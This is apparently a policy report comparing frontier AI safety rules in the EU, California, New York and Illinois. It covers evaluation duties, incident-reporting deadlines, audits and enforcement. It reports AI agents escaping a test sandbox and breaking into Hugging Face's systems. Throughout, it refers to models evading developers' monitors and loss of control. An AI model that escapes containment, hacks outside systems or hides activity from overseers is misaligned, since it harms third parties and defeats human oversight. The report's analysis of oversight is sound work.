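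The incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described a scenario in which AI agents break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. Either government might mistake this for a deliberate attack if the two had no way to talk. But the September texts do not define an incident, and the investor Stephen Wu asked who would staff the channel on each side. The channel also depends on each government learning of an incident quickly, and China's filing rules give developers no specific duty to report what happens during internal development.

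Bessent also said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could usefully compare how they run tests and what they do when a model fails. A deeper exchange would be difficult because the American cyber benchmark is classified and China's published tests contain little about hacking.

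## European Union: safety evidence owed to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them for severe risks and report the results to a regulator. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It does not license models, so a developer can release a model as soon as it has submitted its evidence. AISI, by contrast, can only ask developers for such evidence, and China's compulsory filing tests barely cover severe risks.

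The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them until a year later. In the meantime it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It also depended on companies' goodwill, much as AISI does. *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* (iTnews) reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cyber tools in May 2026, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access.

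### Which models the rules cover

The Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their developers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could harm public health, security or society on a large scale.

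A model belongs in the stricter group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

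Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a model can also become more capable through better data or more computing time when it runs. The Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold to the stricter group, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the stricter duties.

Article 55 of the Act contains four of these duties. According to CSET's summary, developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure. Security is included because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers.

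### From safety framework to model report

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is its longest part.

A developer that signs the Code must first write a safety framework. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and then has another five business days to give the AI Office a copy. The framework defines levels of risk by what a model can do and describes the safeguards each level requires. Every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The American classified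 benchmark covers only one of these.

The framework must also name the people responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Management must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Evaluators need the computing power to test the company's models properly.

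The developer then evaluates the model and decides, by the criteria in its own framework, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It explains the decision in a model report, which it must send to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report describes the model's behaviour, the risks the developer found, its safeguards and any external evaluations. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends a shorter interim version, so customers may have the model before the regulator has all the evidence.

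Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process. The other applies when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

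Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since repeating every test on a minor update wastes effort and good evaluators are scarce. But the first is riskier than it looks, because a developer relying on brief comparisons might miss a jump in ability like the one AISI found between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The second gives a company little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

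### Incident deadlines

Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report to the AI Office within a time that depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
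| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It must also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and give customers a way to report problems.

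Developers have longer to report a death than the hacking of a company because it can take much longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. A cyberattack may also still be under way when the developer discovers it, and a quick warning could help other potential victims. The deadlines apply only to serious incidents, so they would not normally cover the near misses that British ministers want to hear about.

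### Signing and declining

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, for instance, could submit its own safety framework and explain how it meets the Act's requirements.

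Signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, according to CSET, which writes that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. However, Article 55 reserves the formal "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards. Regulators are still likely to judge all developers against the Code, whether or not they have signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be following all three chapters in some other way.

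### What the public does not see

The AI Office receives far more than the public does:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text, except for cuts required by national security law | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | First report, updates and final report | No general duty to publish |
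| Training material | Technical documentation on request | A published summary |

The exception for national security law could matter if the US government tells American developers to keep the results of its classified cyber tests secret.

The Act protects trade secrets in what developers submit, with good reason. Publishing a full account of how a company's filters work, or how testers got past them, would help attackers. Companies may also be franker about a model's failures when competitors and journalists will not read the report. In proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission can override a confidentiality claim if it finds that the material contains no secrets or that the public interest in disclosure outweighs confidentiality.

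However, outsiders cannot check the regulator's work. A hospital choosing between two models cannot compare their full reports, and a researcher who knows of a flaw in a test may never learn that a developer relied on that test. Security justifies hiding attack methods, but is a poor reason to hide whether an outside evaluator took part or which of the Code's exceptions a developer used. California, New York and Illinois rely more on developers to publish information themselves.

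### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

The Commission normally starts by asking the developer for information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to evaluate models gives the EU the compulsory access that some campaigners want in Britain, at least for models on its own market.

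A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, and can inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. It may ask for all the access the company's employees have, and more. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would let the company trace the Commission's use of the model. This stops the developer from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them, which providers in China can do.

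The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. This works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since an order cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The Commission may not be able to evaluate models before release, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes it as having this power. The Commission would probably also lack authority over a model that a company offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

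The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission would set the fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, after giving the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, though investigative steps interrupt that period.

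### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm deals with the requests directly. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first use of the new powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* without naming the companies.

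Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. Some news reports conflated them and said the Commission was reviewing the safety measures of more than 30 firms.

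In October attention turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office sent the companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered inadequate. Constantin had not independently verified the report, but a Commission spokesperson has since confirmed that both companies received requests.

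In November the Commission asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

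In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis. The Commission had not announced proceedings or a fine against either company.

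### A test that goes wrong

If the Commission opens proceedings, it will first have to show that the Act applies. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were being tested when they got out, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents.

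A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the exclusion more narrowly. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would mean little if the Act exempted everything before release. The companies could answer that the exclusion comes first, so Article 55 does not apply to a model in a laboratory if it is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense. They could add that a model's escape does not amount to offering it for sale.

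The official's reading is also awkward because a developer's duty to keep a model contained would begin only after the model had got out. Bloomberg's sources mentioned a more promising argument, that the incidents could reveal a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be easiest to sustain for a model the company was already selling in Europe, because such a model has clearly reached the market.

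Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The notification slightly supports the Commission's position, but a company may notify a regulator as a precaution without conceding that it had to. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act would leave internal development unregulated, as China's rules do.

### Compliance and staff

The second set of August requests provides the clearest public evidence on compliance, and it is not encouraging. More than 30 companies had apparently not published a summary of their training material a year after that duty began, although it is among the easiest duties to check. Some may not have been required to yet, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. Compliance with the safety duties is harder to judge because the reports are confidential.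 The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show only that signing the Code did not prevent serious incidents, and that the AI Office was not satisfied with what the companies first volunteered.

According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The unit has far fewer people than AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, but it has to read developers' reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases as well as run any tests of its own.

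The AI Office has support from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a scientific panel of 60 members, who can advise on methods and warn it of new risks. The European Commission reported that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. But most members work in universities and serve on the panel alongside their usual jobs.

Hiring evaluators will be harder. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert had with an AI developer in at least the previous twelve months. This protects independence, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned how by working for developers. Strict screening would therefore leave the Commission few candidates. It could attract more by paying for long appointments, so that evaluators could afford to turn down developers' work.

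### The cost to European firms

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding Europe back. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but went ahead with those for general-purpose models. Mistral signed the Code despite having joined the appeal.

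Supporters of the rules reply that the stricter duties fall on very few European firms. Most of the models above the threshold are American or Chinese, and a company that can afford such a training run can probably afford to test the result. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the 29-day run described earlier would cost about $14 million. European businesses that build products on other companies' models also benefit, because the developer must tell them about a model's abilities and limits.

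The argument that the threshold spares smaller developers will become less persuasive as computing gets cheaper. A fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller developers whose models are well behind the frontier, and testing will be a larger share of their costs. The Commission can update the threshold and will need to do so. The threshold also doesn't limit the risk that an American developer might release a model later in Europe, or not at all. Neither side has offered good evidence of how much the safety rules have slowed developers down.

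Tension with the United States might also make the Commission hesitate to use its strongest powers, even where it has a sound legal case. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg noted that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension.

### Who writes the tests

The Code leaves much of the safety assessment to developers. A developer chooses most of the tests, runs them, sets the level of risk it will accept and writes the report. It also picks and pays the outside evaluator. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, other campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing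 power and test results.

Defenders of the Code can point out that developers know their models best, and that a fixed official test would soon go out of date, as AISI's did. The Code also has advantages over a voluntary system card. Developers must commit in writing to criteria before they know the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away, and they can be fined for making a false statement to the AI Office. But these measures mainly catch a developer that breaks its own rules or lies, and do much less about one that honestly chooses an easy test.

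The best answer to this criticism is the Commission's power to run its own evaluations, but by early December the Commission had not publicly reported using that power. Even a few well-chosen evaluations could make developers more careful, because no developer could be sure that its own results would go unchecked.

The AI Office is also looking at "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. They would see the stage of development where it is least clear how the Act applies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 to discuss who should qualify as an evaluator, how much evaluators should see and when a developer may cut or delay their findings. The discussion could inform what the AI Office expects of evaluators,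 but the workshop will not give them a legal right to this access.

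## California, New York and Illinois: published safety plans, incident reports and audits

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's most demanding requirements start a year later. All three laws require developers to publish more of their safety evidence than the EU does.

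### Why California chose disclosure

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts to suggest another approach. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. SB 53 adopts key elements of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

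The experts argued that companies already had evidence that lawmakers lacked. One of their examples was the tobacco industry, which knew from its own research that smoking was harmful and hid this from the public for decades. They recommended that developers disclose more about their models and that the state give outsiders ways to check developers' claims, including third-party assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

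The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), helps explain why the state did not also set a safety standard. It cites the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless rules, but those that wait for better evidence may act too late. Disclosure is a reasonable first step because it gives lawmakers a basis for further action if the danger proves large and does little harm if it doesn't.

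The bill therefore "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, as the committee put it. Each developer decides which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them, and the law requires it to publish those rules and follow them. The largest companies were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient.

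The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made reports on internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Other business groups opposed it unless it was amended.

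### Which developers SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's.

Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers, so the state could not use it to fine a smaller one for failing to report. The revenue threshold protects start-ups, but a well-funded company could build a dangerous model before earning much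 revenue.

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It can only recommend changes, because the legislature removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation.

### Published frameworks and reports on new models

A large developer must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

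The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. Another is the risk from models the company uses internally, including models that evade its oversight.

The developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

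A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, so the main effect on companies that already publish system cards is that they can no longer skip one or publish it late.

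Developers can redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### What the state learns in confidence

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Other governments have largely overlooked this stage of development. But the office receives only the developers' own summaries, and SB 53 gives it no power to test the models.

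Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on the investigation of their reports. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

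These whistleblower protections cover few people. An engineer who doesn't work on safety but comes across a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amendments also removed contractors from coverage.

### One incident, three deadlines

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Only one category does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

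These definitions leave out some alarming events. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a report within five days. An agent's hack of another company would usually fall outside the definitions too, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in this way.

New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning that it occurred, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery.

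Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that a model used by its staff has hidden its activity from the company's monitors, and that this qualifies as a critical incident in all three states. These are its deadlines:

| Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, under California and Illinois law, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
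| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The gap between the two states' deadlines could be wider if the evidence came in slowly. If the developer had reasonable grounds to suspect an incident on 1 March but confirmed it only on 10 March, Illinois would still require a report by 4 March. California's deadline could be as late as 25 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

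Illinois asks only for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and the developer can amend the report later. Any argument from companies that 72 hours is too short to work out what happened is therefore weaker. A company that has reported an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours also has little reason to wait another 12 days to tell California.

### What New York adds

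New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She had already agreed with lawmakers to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the original bill because it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

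The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of the bill with California's text, including its definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also introduced a revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some later summaries still list the original version's $100 million threshold for computing costs.

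New York's main additions are the shorter reporting deadline and a dedicated office. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and will administer the act and enforce some of its provisions. If New York hires people who understand frontier models, this could be an advantage over California, which gives the job to an agency responsible for all kinds of emergencies.

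### Illinois brings in auditors

New York's bill originally required audits too, but legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois therefore became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry lobbying against SB 315.

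The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

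The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the state, and even officials who request access may receive a redacted version. State enforcers may therefore see less of the evidence than the auditor the developer hired.

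This audit, like the outside audit in the White House Accord, can expose a developer that ignores its own rules but doesn't test whether those rules are adequate. The assessment of internal controls is more promising because the auditor must state whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out the plan.

From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their contacts and, for private companies, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which ones consider themselves covered. SB 53 does not provide such a list.

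### California prepares for audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also decide when to suspend or remove an auditor.

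Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it put into law one of the expert report's main recommendations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). That is only partly true, because the scheme is voluntary. Developers do have one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

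The second bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The state must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by the law must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, and members of the public can report misconduct.

The news service MLex (2026) sees the two laws as groundwork for compulsory audits. This seems right, and it makes sense for the audits to come later. When an earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the new auditing industry needed time to grow. Illinois is moving faster, and its first audits will be due a year before California's registry has to open.

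### The first year of SB 53

Large developers have had to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Anthropic released one written for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had public frameworks. The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

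OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely when companies write their own rules. The law made a breach of the framework a legal matter rather than at most a broken voluntary promise, but a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

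There is little public evidence about incidents or enforcement. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to announce investigations. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start producing annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information in January 2027. Illinois's first summary is due by January 2029.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies' voluntary disclosures on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. For the December 2025 edition, the researchers asked companies for reports and gathered public information on those that did not supply one. The 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta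 31 and xAI 14.

The fall partly reflects changes in the indicators and in the companies included, so it doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. The edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, which makes it a useful baseline for judging the law. But a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly, because many indicators cover subjects the law doesn't, such as training data. The ranking is also a poor guide to safety. IBM came first, but its models are much smaller than those at the frontier.

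### Do vague promises satisfy the law?

Critics of SB 53 can argue that it rewards vague safety plans. A promise to "consider appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model for a particular hacking skill, so a cautious lawyer would advise the vaguer wording. The $1 million penalty strengthens this objection, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company hundreds of millions of euros.

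Supporters can reply that readers will notice vague wording, and that rivals, journalists and customers can compare frameworks. A company that replaces a precise commitment with a vague one must publish its reasons. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

Public comparison probably does more than the fine to keep the best-known developers honest, because they have reputations to protect. It won't do much about a company that doesn't mind looking careless, and Illinois's higher penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations changes this only slightly. A minimum standard for what a framework must contain would address the problem directly, but the state would then have to decide how much testing is enough, which SB 53 does not require it to do.

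### Does disclosure help rivals and attackers?

As in the EU, publishing safety information could help attackers, and details of a company's tests could also save competitors months of work. SB 53 allows companies to redact what they publish and requires only summaries of their risk assessments. It also keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. With these protections, the risk to companies seems small, and the developers that were publishing frameworks voluntarily had evidently judged it acceptable.

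Too much redaction is the greater danger. Developers decide what counts as a trade secret, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a sensitive method or an embarrassing result. Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted text, so they could at least say whether the missing parts contradict the published ones.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Industry groups warn of a patchwork in which each state adds its own rules, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes the laws this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that the three laws are similar enough to create a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models everywhere. Hochul likewise described New York's law as creating a "unified benchmark" with California's, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI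 safety and transparency bill*.

The second view is more persuasive for now. Two laws conflict in the strict sense only when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. A developer can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. It can publish one framework, report incidents within 72 hours and commission one annual audit. It still has to deal with three sets of officials, who could interpret the same words differently. Compliance would cost more if many more states adopted their own definitions, but so far states have mostly copied California. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

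### The federal challenge

President Trump wants one national AI policy and has tried to discourage state laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

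An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws after this one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois and California passed their audit laws the following summer.

Challengers could argue that the laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. That argument would be hard to win, because SB 53 treats Californian developers the same as others. The Supreme Court also upheld a California rule in 2023 on pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

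The First Amendment argument is stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech. A developer could say that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject, catastrophic risk. California could answer that SB 53 asks companies to describe their own safety procedures, and that these descriptions are closer to factual information about a product. The duty to report incidents to officials confidentially looks easiest to defend, since it concerns events and requires no public statement.

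Congress could override the state laws, and the proposed FRONTIER Act is one of the bills that deal with their future. California can already let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify in either state because its voluntary cyber tests include no standard for reporting incidents.

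## Hugging Face and Medicare: harm before release

Most of the laws and agreements described so far apply when a developer releases a model or is about to. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed outside organisations in two incidents that did not depend on any release. In June, an agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

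### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but an unnamed research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

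The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran their own code in 41 places on Hugging Face's live dataset service, gained administrator control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used accounts and systems belonging to other third parties, apparently with little damage. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

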